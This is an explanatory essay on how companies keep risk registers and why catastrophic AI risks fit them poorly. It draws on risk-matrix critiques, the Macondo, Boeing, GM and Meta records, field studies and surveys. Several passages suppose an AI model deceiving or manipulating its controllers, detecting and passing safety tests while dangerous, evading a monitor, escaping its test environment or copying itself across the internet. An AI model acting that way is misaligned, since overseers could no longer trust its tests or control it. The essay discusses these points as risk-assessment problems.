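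Listing each risk in its own row also hides causes that the risks share. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, warn that a general-purpose model could fail in several high-stakes areas at once. Suppose a company uses one model to write code, answer customers and watch for intruders, and gives each use its own row with a 1% chance of serious failure in a year. The rows would be the same whether the failures were independent, in which case the chance of all three in the same year would be one in a million, or all came from one flaw in the model, in which case it would be one in a hundred.

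The way a company divides up a risk also affects its score. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) points out that a more detailed description produces more rows with lower ratings. On the grid above, a single entry with a 6% chance and top severity scores 15. If someone splits it into eight scenarios of 0.75% each, each scores 5, and the risk seems to have gone away. A matrix offers no valid way to combine the eight scores.

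It is also unclear who should own the risk's row in the register. Koessler and Schuett apply a technique from system safety to the control of a dangerous model, and they list engineers, researchers, managers, automated mechanisms and other AI systems among those who must act. Control could fail if any of them missed a warning. The race between developers also adds to the risk, and nobody inside one company has authority over that race.

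The hardest problem is that a model may affect the evidence about itself, which a faulty aircraft brake can't do. Koessler and Schuett list a model deceiving or manipulating its controllers among the reasons that safeguards might fail. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned, and has a test that catches 90% of such models and never flags a safe one. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%. But models sometimes detect that they are being tested. If every dangerous model did so and behaved well, the chance would stay at 10% however many times the model passed, yet the register would record the same pass as it would if the test had worked.

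### Which repairs work

*The risk of using risk matrices* (Thomas, 2013), a master's thesis that covers the same 30 papers, argues that the flaws are inherent in a matrix's structure and that companies should use decision analysis instead. Koessler and Schuett disagree and strongly recommend matrices to companies trying to build AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, partly because a matrix lets a company compare catastrophes with its other risks. But they don't think that matrices, or any of the other established techniques they review, are sufficient for catastrophic risks.

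Logarithmic scales are the most effective way to fix the arithmetic. Each band covers, for example, a tenfold range, and the company adds as many bands as it needs. If severity band 1 starts at $100,000, the lawsuit is in band 4 and the catastrophe in band 9. If likelihood band 1 starts at 0.01%, the lawsuit is in band 4 and the catastrophe in band 2. Because each band represents another factor of ten, the company must add the two band numbers instead of multiplying them, which gives the catastrophe a score of 11 and the lawsuit a score of 8.

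Such scales remove the cap on severity and reduce range compression. If the lowest likelihood band has a floor, they also avoid the problem with Cox's green row, because the row no longer reaches down to zero. But people find them hard to read. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic axes, against 93% for ordinary ones. Labels such as 1, 5 and 25 help, and a company can safely multiply them.

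Giving severity more weight than likelihood doesn't help rank a catastrophe above a lawsuit if both fall in the top severity band. Koessler and Schuett therefore suggest adding a "global" band above "catastrophic". The extra band is needed because "catastrophic" can mean a single death in an existing matrix for AI that they mention. Barrett and colleagues make a similar change to one of NIST's impact scales, adding factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society.

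Even with "global" as band 6, the catastrophe scores 1 × 6 = 6 against the lawsuit's 20, and the company would have to raise severity to the eighth power before the catastrophe came first. It is easier to set the priority of each cell by hand, as Koessler and Schuett do. In their example, a global harm in the third-highest likelihood band gets top priority, while a major harm in the highest likelihood band gets only the second. The company still has to decide what priority to give global harms in the lowest band, which is where the 0.1% catastrophe is, and that is a value judgment that no scoring method can replace.

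For risks with no track record, Koessler and Schuett propose replacing likelihood with vulnerability, which a company rates as high, medium or low, mainly by asking what safeguards exist and how well they work. The company doesn't have to invent a frequency, and a missing safeguard raises the rating even if nothing has gone wrong yet. This is a real improvement for misalignment, but the company can no longer calculate an expected loss to compare with the lawsuit's, and a far-fetched danger with no safeguards would rank very high. The rating also relies partly on tests of the safeguards, which a deceptive model could distort.

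The last proposal is to score the sources of a catastrophe instead of the catastrophe itself. The register would replace "takeover by misaligned AI" with the dangerous abilities and tendencies that could lead to it, and "terrorist attack with a novel pathogen" with rows about users getting past particular safeguards. This proposal goes furthest towards solving the problem of ownership, because a developer can test for many of these sources and assign each one to somebody who can act on it.

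Listing sources of risk makes severity harder to rate, though. If a model gets around one monitoring system in a test, the direct damage may be zero, and a row scored on direct damage would rank at the bottom. If the company instead scores the row on the severity of the final catastrophe, it needs to know how much the failure contributes, which depends on every other safeguard. A list of sources can't show how they combine. Probabilistic risk assessment, which traces chains of failures, and safety cases, which set out an argument with its evidence, are better suited to showing this.

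A company could also leave the likelihood unscored. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to be able to check practices for identifying and reducing risks, even where nobody can yet measure the probability or consequences. On a register, that could mean writing "unknown" under likelihood, ranking the risk by severity alone, and recording what evidence would justify a number.

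## What accident investigations and court records reveal

The files of accident investigators and courts sometimes include a company's risk register, along with emails and testimony about what staff knew when they wrote it. Comparing them can help an outsider tell whether a danger was missing because nobody had thought of it or because somebody left it out. One register that became public this way belonged to the engineers who planned BP's Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico.

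### A blowout filed under cost

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well onto the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and ignited. Eleven men died, and almost five million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf over the next 87 days. BOEMRE, the agency that then regulated US offshore drilling, published its official account in *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011).

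A BP standard from January 2009 required every facility to keep a risk register with a description of each risk and a plan for managing it. The standard also told BP's businesses to look for places where staff had grown used to a danger or to weak safety controls. For drilling, BP recommended a web-based risk tool, but the Macondo engineers made their own spreadsheet instead, listing risks and the people who were supposed to reduce them.

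The spreadsheet listed 23 risks and had eight categories for them: health and safety, environmental, reputation, cost, schedule, production, reserves, and net present value. The engineers used only cost, schedule, and production. They put under cost a well control problem, which is a failure to hold back the oil and gas underground.

So the team had foreseen the kind of event that killed 11 people, and could have listed it under safety. There may be an innocent explanation for why it didn't. On 8 March, six weeks before the disaster, oil or gas had entered the same well and gone unnoticed for about 30 minutes without causing a blowout. An engineer who has seen such events end in lost rig time might well record the usual consequence rather than the worst one. Even so, the spreadsheet listed no risks under health and safety.

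None of the eight categories was for legal risk, and the team didn't use the closest one, reputation. Macondo is therefore good evidence that a register can record a deadly event as a business loss, but it isn't evidence that lawyers or fear of lawsuits influenced how the event was recorded.

BOEMRE found that the engineering team did no risk analysis in the register after 20 June 2009, ten months before the blowout, and concluded that the team had used it only to design the well. John Guide, a BP manager, had testified that the team used a register throughout the drilling.

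Many of the dangerous decisions came later. The investigators listed seven that saved BP money and rig time, and judged that five increased the risk. For example, the team could have fitted 21 centralizers, which keep the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can fill the space around it, but it fitted six. One engineer wrote in an email about this choice, "who cares, it's done, end of story, we'll probably be fine". The investigators found no evidence that the cost-cutting decisions went through the register, the web-based tool or any other formal risk assessment. They also found no statement by BP staff that anyone had knowingly traded safety for money. Some changes to the well's design did go through a formal review.

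BP's performance reviews suggest why staff would naturally use the three categories. Investigators read the 2009 reviews of 13 people who worked on Macondo, and 12 of the reviews included cost savings as a measure of performance. Drilling staff had no comparable measure for occupational safety. People whose bosses judge them on cost and schedule will probably write a register that describes dangers to cost and schedule, even if they care about safety.

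BOEMRE names the failure of a cement barrier as a central cause of the blowout, and a better label in the risk register would not have prevented that failure. BOEMRE attributes the deaths and pollution to poor risk management, last-minute changes, missed warning signs and a poor response once the well was flowing. The register was one part of that poor risk management. Nobody updated it after June 2009, so listing the well control entry under "health and safety" would probably have made little difference.

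### Boeing's directors and aircraft safety

At Macondo, a team of engineers owned the risk register. A shareholder lawsuit against Boeing's directors shows how a board decides which risks it wants to hear about.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors on Boeing's behalf, arguing that poor oversight had cost the company billions. Such claims are very hard to win in Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated, because shareholders must show that directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks, or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings.

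The complaint described a board whose risk process left out the main danger of its product. The audit committee oversaw risk but concentrated on financial risk, and no committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The board didn't discuss safety regularly, and managers had no set procedure for bringing safety problems to it. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the claim. It held that the shareholders had adequately alleged that directors failed to set up a system for overseeing safety and that they ignored the first crash as a warning.

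At that stage a judge must assume that the facts in a complaint are true and draw reasonable inferences in favour of the people suing. The ruling therefore establishes only that a board that behaved as alleged could be liable. The parties settled for $237.5 million, so no trial tested whether Boeing's board had behaved that way. The allegations were better founded than most, though. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect company records before they sue, so the complaint could draw on the board's minutes and papers. Where those papers didn't mention safety, the judge could infer that the directors hadn't discussed it.

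That inference gives directors a strong reason to create paperwork. The corporate law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) told clients that the decision was a reminder for boards to oversee "mission critical" product safety. It added that the reminder to document this oversight, in a form the company can show to shareholders, was perhaps "even more important for litigation purposes". This is sound legal advice and also an example of the defensive record-keeping that Michael Power described.

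The board's duty covers harm to outsiders only indirectly. The settlement money went to Boeing because the legal injury was the company's loss, not the passengers' deaths. Even so, the ruling gives directors a useful incentive, because a risk committee that ignores whether the product kills people is a legal liability. The same reasoning could apply to a company whose main product is a powerful AI model, but the court could easily call aircraft safety central to Boeing's business because it is heavily regulated and has a long record of accidents.

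### The words General Motors discouraged

Boeing's directors got into trouble over information missing from their records. Other companies have worried about what they put in writing, and General Motors (GM) trained engineers to choose their words with that in mind.

US law requires a carmaker to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety-related defect. In 2014 GM admitted missing this deadline for an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position, cut the power and in some cases stop the airbags from deploying. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) links the switches to 124 deaths and 275 injuries. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM paid $35 million, the maximum penalty for a related series of violations.

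A slide from a January 2008 GM training session, attached to the order, lists "judgment words" that engineers should avoid in reports and presentations. Some would be absurd in an engineering report, such as "rolling sarcophagus", "Hindenburg" and "widow-maker". Others are ordinary words for danger, including "dangerous", "serious", "critical", "life-threatening" and "catastrophic". The list also includes "defect" and "safety related", and carmakers are legally required to notify NHTSA of safety-related defects.

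The next slide suggests replacements:

| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Bad | Below specification |
| Defective | Does not perform to design |
| Failed | Broke and separated 10 mm |

Some of the replacements the slides suggested are improvements. One replaces "failed" with a description of a flame that grew to 100 mm in 15 seconds and then went out, which is far more useful to an engineer. The slides also told staff to make sure product risks were "addressed and closed out". They contrasted vague complaints from people who drove company cars with precise ones, such as a report that the wipers ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes.

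But the guidance also discouraged people from writing down how bad a problem was. The driver comments that GM called unhelpful included "Dangerous ... almost caused accident" and "This is a safety and security issue". A precise description would have been even more useful, but someone deciding which of a hundred reports to open first needs to know that one of them describes a near-crash. Many risk matrices label their highest severity bands "catastrophic" and "critical", so an engineer who followed this list would have had trouble filling one in.

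To take an invented example, an equivalent rule at an AI developer might turn "the model deceived its testers" into "model output differed from expected output in three of 40 tests". The second version adds a number, but a manager reading it could easily mistake the problem for a minor bug.

Judging by the slides, the trainers almost certainly had litigation in mind. They told engineers to consider how they would react if their words appeared in a newspaper or on television, and they reproduced memos from other carmakers as examples. One was a 1999 DaimlerChrysler memo that lawyers had introduced at a trial about vehicles that slipped from park into reverse. In it, a senior safety manager set out the pros and cons of a survey that NHTSA wanted in order to find the cause. One "significant" risk the manager listed was that the survey could give "product liability credence to a hypothesis we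 have long ignored".

That sentence is a direct example of a risk assessment that tracks legal exposure. The proposed survey was already about the danger to drivers, but the risk the manager listed was that the company might find out the hypothesis was right. Because he wrote it down, a jury saw it, and GM then used his memo to teach its engineers what not to write.

It is much less clear how much harm the GM guidance did. The session was for engineers who worked on interior trim, and nothing in the order links it to the late recall of the ignition switches. But in a statement about the settlement, NHTSA (2014) connected the slides to a wider fault in the company's values and said GM had discouraged words essential to engineers. The order required GM to disavow statements that diluted the safety message, and unlike most of the other obligations, this one has no end date.

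The order also required GM to share something like a risk register with NHTSA. Every month for a year, GM had to list each safety issue its investigators were considering for vehicles already on the road, with a description and the models affected. The order also barred GM from postponing a meeting about a recall on the grounds that it hadn't yet found the precise cause or a remedy. Engineers may need a long time to find the proof they want before using the word "defect", so this rule probably addressed the problem more directly than any change in vocabulary.

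### Lawyers' advice on Meta's research

GM's slides were about how staff describe a danger they have already found, while the records in a case against Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, deal with whether staff should study a danger at all and whom they should tell.

The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 under its consumer protection law over harm to young users. During the case Meta handed over, and then tried to take back, four documents in which its researchers discussed lawyers' advice. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, which Judge Yvonne Williams signed on 23 October 2025, describes them:

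- In two documents, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their work that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use it.
- A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits.
- The fourth concerned legal advice on a presentation about teenagers' exposure to harmful content, which researchers planned to give to Meta's executives.

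Removing a finding makes a document less complete, but if lawyers block a study, the company never produces the finding, and no later search of its files will turn it up. Changing a presentation to executives matters most for a risk register, because executives can only rank the dangers they hear about. The order doesn't show whether or how that presentation changed.

Attorney-client privilege normally keeps conversations between a company and its lawyers confidential. Judge Williams applied an exception for advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She noted that the documents date from after a large related lawsuit had begun, and that Meta did not dispute their contents. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its potential liability. Probable cause is a low standard, and she wrote in a footnote that the court was not deciding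 whether Meta had actually done this.

Meta disagreed with the ruling. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* quotes the company's reply that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". In January 2026, a federal court and a state court in California considered the same four documents and ruled in Meta's favour. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the Chamber and NetChoice, both business groups, filed in support of Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal court considered sworn statements from the employees involved, which Judge Williams had declined to do. It found that versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state court held that legal advice on the direction of future research, and on whether to publish it, stays confidential unless someone destroys evidence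 or conceals it in litigation.

The disagreement continued through 2026. Judge Williams refused to reconsider her order (Curley, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*, 2026). In June, a federal magistrate judge again declined to apply the exception but ordered Meta to hand over more versions of a disputed slide deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). In July, the D.C. Court of Appeals left Williams's order in place. The appeal court did not have to decide whether she was right, because Meta could have won only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion (MLex, *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*, 2026).

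The courts' dispute over confidentiality matters less than it seems to the question of what companies record. If Judge Williams is right, Meta's lawyers may have helped it hide evidence. The California judges' view would allow a company's lawyers to steer its research away from subjects that would look bad in court and keep that advice secret, so the company could know less about the harm it causes without anyone breaking a rule.

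The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice describe this kind of advice as routine. They write that lawyers review drafts for phrases an opponent could exploit and warn staff that a note saying "this is negligence" can become a smoking gun. Their brief cites a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. There is a reasonable case for this work, since one employee's guess can look to a jury like the company's settled view. The groups also argue that companies will stop asking for frank legal advice if courts can expose it. But their defence depends on such editing being normal, so it also supports the suspicion that lawyers review many internal records before anyone else reads them.

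The Boeing ruling makes it legally risky for a board to have no record of discussing safety, but cases like Meta's make a detailed record risky too. A board can most easily limit both risks by recording that it spent 40 minutes on product safety and leaving out what it heard.

### Federal demands for AI incident records

AI developers now face these pressures. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

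The FTC is using its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. In a deception case, investigators compare what a company told the public with what its own staff wrote. Suppose a developer says its models stay inside their test environments, but its incident log records one that got out. The developer could correct the public statement, which would be good for everyone, or make future log entries vaguer.

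Developers could also have lawyers run their incident reviews in the hope of keeping them confidential. Privilege covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so the FTC could still ask what the model did. The secrecy might do more harm inside the company, because if engineers need a lawyer's approval to circulate an account of a near miss, fewer colleagues will see it, and they will see it later. If the model is dangerous, the people about to start the next training run may need that account most.

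Demands for records could equally improve them. A developer looks careless if it can't give a regulator an incident log, and staff may work more thoroughly if they expect an outsider to read what they write. The FTC can also ask for records before any disaster, so a developer can't count on keeping them private just because nothing has gone badly wrong. How candour changes will depend partly on whether the law protects honest reports. For now, any effect on what AI companies write down is a prediction based on other industries.

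### What disasters and lawsuits leave out

These records have a great advantage over surveys and public statements because people wrote them for their own use, before they knew how events would turn out. A BP engineer filling in a spreadsheet in 2009, for example, was not writing for researchers. But the records become public only when something goes wrong or somebody sues, so nobody can work out from them how common the problem is.

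The Macondo risk register filed well control under cost. If 90% of drilling teams filed such risks that way, the label would do little to explain why this well blew out and the others didn't, whereas if only 5% did, it would suggest an unusually careless team. BOEMRE's findings are consistent with either rate, because its investigators had no reason to collect the registers of wells that never blew out.

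Lawsuits also skew which documents become public. Lawyers look for the most damaging pages in a company's files, and the public then sees four documents from Meta or a dozen slides from GM. A company whose engineers wrote candidly about a danger and fixed it in time may never be sued, so its register stays private. Evidence from courts and accident inquiries will therefore make registers look worse than they are on average, but these cases can't show by how much.

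The GM training session gives the best sign of what is missing. Several case studies precede the slides on vocabulary and are laid out much like rows in a register, with the condition, its effect, the action taken, the number of vehicles and the estimated cost. In one, GM had found that the headliner, the padding inside the roof, might not absorb enough energy when a person's head hit it in a crash. GM planned to add material to about 67,000 Chevrolet Equinoxes and Pontiac Torrents, at an estimated cost of $2 million, and to about 122,000 Chevrolet Cobalts for $8.9 million. The slides openly list the causes, including four changes of manager in four years and inadequate mentoring of employees. GM also tightened its own limit on the head-injury score in a single test, from 867 to 680.

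GM told its engineers to avoid the word "dangerous", but it also recorded a danger, paid to fix it and changed its methods. The hazard could have killed people one at a time, far short of a catastrophe. Action was likely because the cars might break a federal safety standard, so the same repair would address both the legal risk and the risk to passengers. Another case study in the session concerned a floor mat that could restrict the accelerator pedal in the 2007 Saturn Outlook and GMC Acadia. GM redesigned the mat for new cars, but the entry under "field action" for cars that customers already owned is "None".

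## What field studies and surveys of risk management find

Unlike courts and accident investigators, researchers who interview managers and sit in on meetings can study companies on ordinary days and ask the people who fill in a risk register how they use it. Companies have to agree to be studied, usually on condition of anonymity, and managers may describe their own work too favorably. The most detailed studies cover banks and industrial firms and predate today's AI.

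### Risk officers at seven banks

Anette Mikes of Harvard Business School tested Michael Power's prediction that companies would keep extending risk measurement into areas that need judgement. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) draws on 75 interviews at two large banks between 2001 and 2005 and 53 more at five others between 2006 and 2010. Four of the seven banks put measurement at the centre of risk management, and the other three relied more on judgement.

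Fraser Bank (a pseudonym) went furthest in measuring risk. It combined its loss estimates into one figure called economic capital, the largest loss it should expect in a year at a chosen level of confidence. At 99% confidence, the bank should lose more than that in only one year out of 100, but the figure doesn't show how much more.

Fraser's risk officers considered market and credit risks well under control because they could measure them and trade or insure them. They classed strategic and legal risks as uncontrollable. This counts against the idea that a company's risk system naturally comes to centre on lawsuits. Fraser gave the most attention to the risks with the best data, and no data exist for a catastrophe that has never happened.

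Business units could also bargain over the numbers. Fraser's fastest-growing business unit objected when a new model assigned it much more capital. After a two-year dispute, the head of the team behind the model left the bank with his staff. His successor came from the unit that had objected. In 2002 the bank unanimously approved a method that raised every division's allocation, but none radically.

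Risk officers at two other banks that favoured measurement decided that extreme events were someone else's responsibility. At Bank A, the chief risk officer left major changes in the business environment for the chief executive and the board to consider. Both banks lost a lot of money in the financial crisis. Afterwards, the director of risk methods at Bank B told Mikes, "Our risk assessment wouldn't anticipate the catastrophic circumstances". The director added that it had not been the risk team's job even to suggest that the board act.

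At Bank E, by contrast, the risk department had to approve each large loan. Its deputy chief risk officer described turning down an American sugar company with healthy accounts because the business depended on government subsidies. Colleagues complained, but the subsidies ended and the company failed. At Goethebank, also sceptical of models, senior risk officers gave the board reports on the most dangerous things that could happen. Meeting schedules there allowed 15 to 30 minutes for risk statistics and 45 to 90 minutes for special topics that nobody could quantify.

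These examples show that risk officers can change decisions, particularly when they can veto them. People tend to remember the refusals that turned out well, though. Even at Goethebank, analysts noticed a worsening trend in the insurance division's share portfolio in 2002, but the bank took corrective action only after the losses had reached its accounts. All these dangers also threatened the bank itself. Mikes's interviews include no case in which a risk officer blocked a profitable deal because it would hurt people outside the bank.

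### One system in three Italian companies

Arena, Arnaboldi and Azzone (2010), in *The organizational dynamics of Enterprise Risk Management*, followed three Italian companies from 2002 to 2008, conducting 41 interviews with 23 managers. All three companies said they had adopted enterprise risk management (ERM), but their practices differed greatly.

Phoedrus, a gas company, adopted enterprise risk management (ERM) because its parent company told it to. In 2003 an internal auditor sent managers a 26-item questionnaire, struggled to get answers, and never repeated the exercise. The main visible result was a statement in internal control reports that the company had carried out an enterprise-wide risk analysis. Managers could barely remember the exercise when the researchers asked about it.

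Phoedrus had a separate department, headed by a chemical engineer, that assessed dangers to workers and the environment, though an outsider who found only that questionnaire might conclude that the company neglected safety. Site managers used the department's findings to draw up spending plans, which the company treated as priority investments. This system dated from 1994, when a new Italian law required companies to analyse workplace risks and protect their staff. The law created legal exposure and also helped to produce real safety work, almost none of which went through ERM.

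Cicero, a telecommunications company, introduced enterprise risk management (ERM) in 2005 to comply with a code for listed companies. Managers rated risks as high, medium or low in an annual questionnaire. When the researchers asked how the results fitted into the budget, the head of budgeting began by replying, "What is ERM? Should I know it?" The head of security was the only manager who valued the exercise, and used it to keep up with regulations when planning the department's work. This is direct evidence that a company-wide risk exercise influenced decisions through legal compliance, although it comes from one manager at one company.

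At the third company, Virgilio, ERM affected budgets and pay. Virgilio sold automation and information technology, and an investigation into alleged illegal payments had damaged its finances and reputation. The company measured risks by their effect on operating profit. Risk managers worked inside each business unit, and bonuses depended partly on how much profit was at risk. Managers told the researchers that having to write risks into the budget made them notice targets they might miss.

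Virgilio required business units to budget for any event with a probability above 50% and a financial impact above a set threshold. A catastrophe with a one-in-1,000 chance would be too unlikely to qualify. Headquarters kept a reserve for some big events that the units had overlooked, such as the failure of a large project, but this was also meant to protect profit.

Arena and colleagues think that expressing risk as lost profit helped make it relevant to Virgilio's managers. If they are right, people who want a company to act on harm to outsiders may get managers' attention by expressing that harm as lost profit, but this leaves out any harm the company wouldn't have to pay for. The researchers deliberately chose three dissimilar companies and don't treat them as representative, so the study can't show how often each pattern occurs.

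### Risks that people know about but leave out

Project managers use registers more often than boards do, and they sometimes leave out risks they already know about. Elmar Kutsch and Mark Hall studied this among information technology project managers in *Deliberate ignorance in project risk management* (2010). Some managers ignored a risk because they considered it outside the project's scope or couldn't establish whether it was real. Other risks were taboo because mentioning them might alarm a client or senior colleagues. A risk may therefore be missing from a register for social reasons rather than legal ones.

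Companies may also discuss dangers that they don't put in a register. For *Risk Management Unveiling and Taming Danger*, Grassin-Drake (2016) interviewed executives and board members in industries including banking, pharmaceuticals and retail. The interviewees said they found risks through open-ended conversations that questioned colleagues' assumptions, then used categories, probabilities and regular reports to assess and track those risks. So a register can look mechanical even if the discussion behind it was imaginative. But executives have good reason to describe their work as imaginative, and interviews alone can't show how often the best ideas are kept when risks are scored.

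Arena, Arnaboldi and Palermo (2017), in *The dynamics of (dis)integrated risk management*, compared enterprise risk management in two large organisations and found pressures in both that undermined the ideal of one shared system. A summary by one of the researchers in LSE Business Review (2018) suggests that long exercises to list and combine "key" risks tend to have little relevance for line managers, while informal "risk talk" may help them a great deal. At an AI developer, such talk might be two engineers comparing notes about a strange test result, which could make the model safer without leaving anything for a board or regulator to check.

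### Documents that let work begin

Paperwork can also make a workplace more dangerous. In *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022) call a document an "enabling device" when it allows work to start. For example, a contract might require a builder to submit a safety plan before digging a trench, and the builder can then start digging even if nobody has made the trench less likely to collapse. People may then take less care because they believe the plan has dealt with the danger.

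Hutchinson and colleagues argue that a written plan makes assumptions seem more real and lets people feel they have solved a problem. Over time, managers may focus on maintaining the document instead of reducing the danger. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how common this is. An AI developer could have the same problem if it required a completed risk assessment before launch but set no limit on how much risk was acceptable.

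Observation of safety staff gives the theory some support. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety to others and social tasks. The professionals found it hard to work on physical safety and often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve. Line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, go further and argue that such activity is primarily a performance, though they accept that it may also help prevent injuries.

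Audits often examine the paperwork itself, when they should check whether it reflects the work. In the podcast episode *Do audits improve the safety of work*, Ben Hutchinson discusses a study of 327 corrective actions, the changes that companies make in response to audit findings. The episode notes describe only a weak connection between audits and improvements in physical safety. *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, a paper on workplace safety audits, identifies related failures, including producing paperwork only for the audit, chasing a better score, and leaving workers out of the process.

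RMIT's *Decluttering Safety* notes that construction had 9% of Australia's workers but 23% of work-related deaths in 2023, despite extensive safety systems. These figures don't show that the systems are useless, because construction is dangerous work and the death rate might have been higher without them.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for much larger disasters, including huge oil spills, accidents at nuclear power stations and nuclear war. The organisations that wrote these plans had little or no experience of such events, so they had no good basis for claiming the plans would work. Clarke called the plans "fantasy documents" and argued that they served largely to convince others that experts had the danger under control.

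The fantasy documents Clarke describes do cover the catastrophe, often in great detail. An AI developer could have a long, sincere plan for containing a model that had copied itself across the internet, but no evidence that anyone could carry it out. Drills would help expose missing equipment or slow decisions, but they can't fully simulate an opponent that adapts to the response.

### Why share values don't answer the question

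Other researchers have studied whether ERM makes companies more valuable. In *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (2011), Robert Hoyt and Andre Liebenberg found that US insurers with ERM had market values roughly 20% higher, relative to their assets, than those without it. Well-run companies may be more likely to adopt ERM, so even with statistical adjustments it is hard to tell whether ERM caused the difference.

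Even a perfect study of this kind would not measure harm to outsiders. If a software company changes its contracts so that customers bear any losses its AI causes, its shares may rise because it faces less risk, but its customers are no safer. If it instead buys a safeguard against harm it would never have had to pay for, its shares may fall.

Disasters that didn't happen are no easier to count. NC State's *The Value Proposition for ERM* acknowledges that companies struggle to measure the value of an event not occurring and to link that value firmly to ERM. Its case study relies partly on self-reported benefits, such as greater awareness of risk. If a catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, a company with no safeguards would still have about a 99% chance of avoiding it for ten years.

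### What companies worry about when they use AI

Surveys of AI risk reach far more companies than interviews do, but their results depend heavily on the answers respondents can choose from. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites a McKinsey survey in which 64% of respondents named inaccuracy as a concern, 63% regulatory compliance and 60% cybersecurity.

McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2023* offered a fuller list. It asked people at companies that used AI which risks of generative AI their organisations considered relevant, and which they were working to reduce. The options were:

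- inaccuracy, cybersecurity and explainability
- intellectual property infringement, regulatory compliance and personal privacy
- job displacement, fairness and the organisation's reputation
- national security, physical safety, environmental impact and political stability

Inaccuracy ranked first, with 56% of respondents calling it relevant and 32% working to reduce it. Cybersecurity ranked second, with 53% calling it relevant and 38% working to reduce it. Only 14% chose national security, 11% physical safety and 10% political stability.

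The survey's options did not include mass death or loss of control over AI. Someone worried about an AI-assisted pandemic could have ticked "physical safety" or "national security", but so could someone worried about a warehouse robot or a leak of defence data. The survey therefore can't show that companies had considered catastrophe and dismissed it. Legal concerns did rank high, with regulatory compliance at 45%. But the top answer, inaccuracy, is mainly a product performance problem, and it can hurt customers whether or not anyone sues.

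Interview studies can narrow the answers in the same way. For *Approaching Emergent Risks*, McGee (2024) interviewed nine practitioners at different organisations in the UK financial sector about how they manage AI risk. McGee recognises that AI failures in finance could severely affect society. But the study, like the ISO vocabulary standard, defines risk by its effect on an organisation's goals, which gives interviewees little reason to mention harm that would never affect the company.

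### Companies that use AI and companies that build it

Most companies in these surveys use AI that somebody else built, and many of them can reasonably leave extinction off their registers. A shoe chain that uses a chatbot to answer delivery questions can't test the underlying model for dangerous biological knowledge or delay its release. If it added "AI escapes human control" to its register, it could list no useful response and no owner with authority over the danger. The chain should concentrate on wrong answers, customer data and what happens if the supplier's service fails.

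This excuse is weaker for some users. A company that runs a power grid or a water system can cause mass harm with a fairly ordinary model by letting it control critical equipment. Its register should include that possibility, because the company decides what the model can control. Banks may also create a shared danger if many rely on the same model.

The companies that build the most capable models don't have that excuse. They choose what to train, which tests to run, how to protect the model from theft and whether to release it. They may be the only people who can act before a dangerous model reaches anyone else. If one of their registers listed copyright claims and outages but not loss of control, that would be a serious omission, even if a shoe shop's register had the same wording.

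General business surveys provide almost no information about this second group. If five frontier developers took part in a survey of 1,000 companies, they would make up 0.5% of the sample. The published percentages would be almost the same whether all five or none of them named catastrophe as their greatest concern.

Some companies, such as Google, build frontier models and also use AI throughout their own businesses. They need separate register entries for the two roles, because the people who can fix a faulty advertising tool may have no say over whether to release a dangerous model. A company that uses AI can also become a builder by modifying someone else's model. If it downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and removes the safeguards, it takes on part of the builder's responsibility, even if it still calls itself a user.

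## What companies tell investors about AI risk

Unlike survey results, securities filings identify the company, so anyone can look up what Alphabet or Meta told shareholders about AI in a given year. This has also been possible for Anthropic since October 2026. Companies word these filings carefully because they can face fines and lawsuits for misleading investors. But the law requires them to answer a narrow question.

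### What the law requires

A rule called Item 105 requires companies to discuss, in the risk factors section of their US filings, the "material factors" that make buying their shares or other securities speculative or risky (National Law Review). A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. The rule also requires companies to explain how each risk affects them or their securities (FindLaw).

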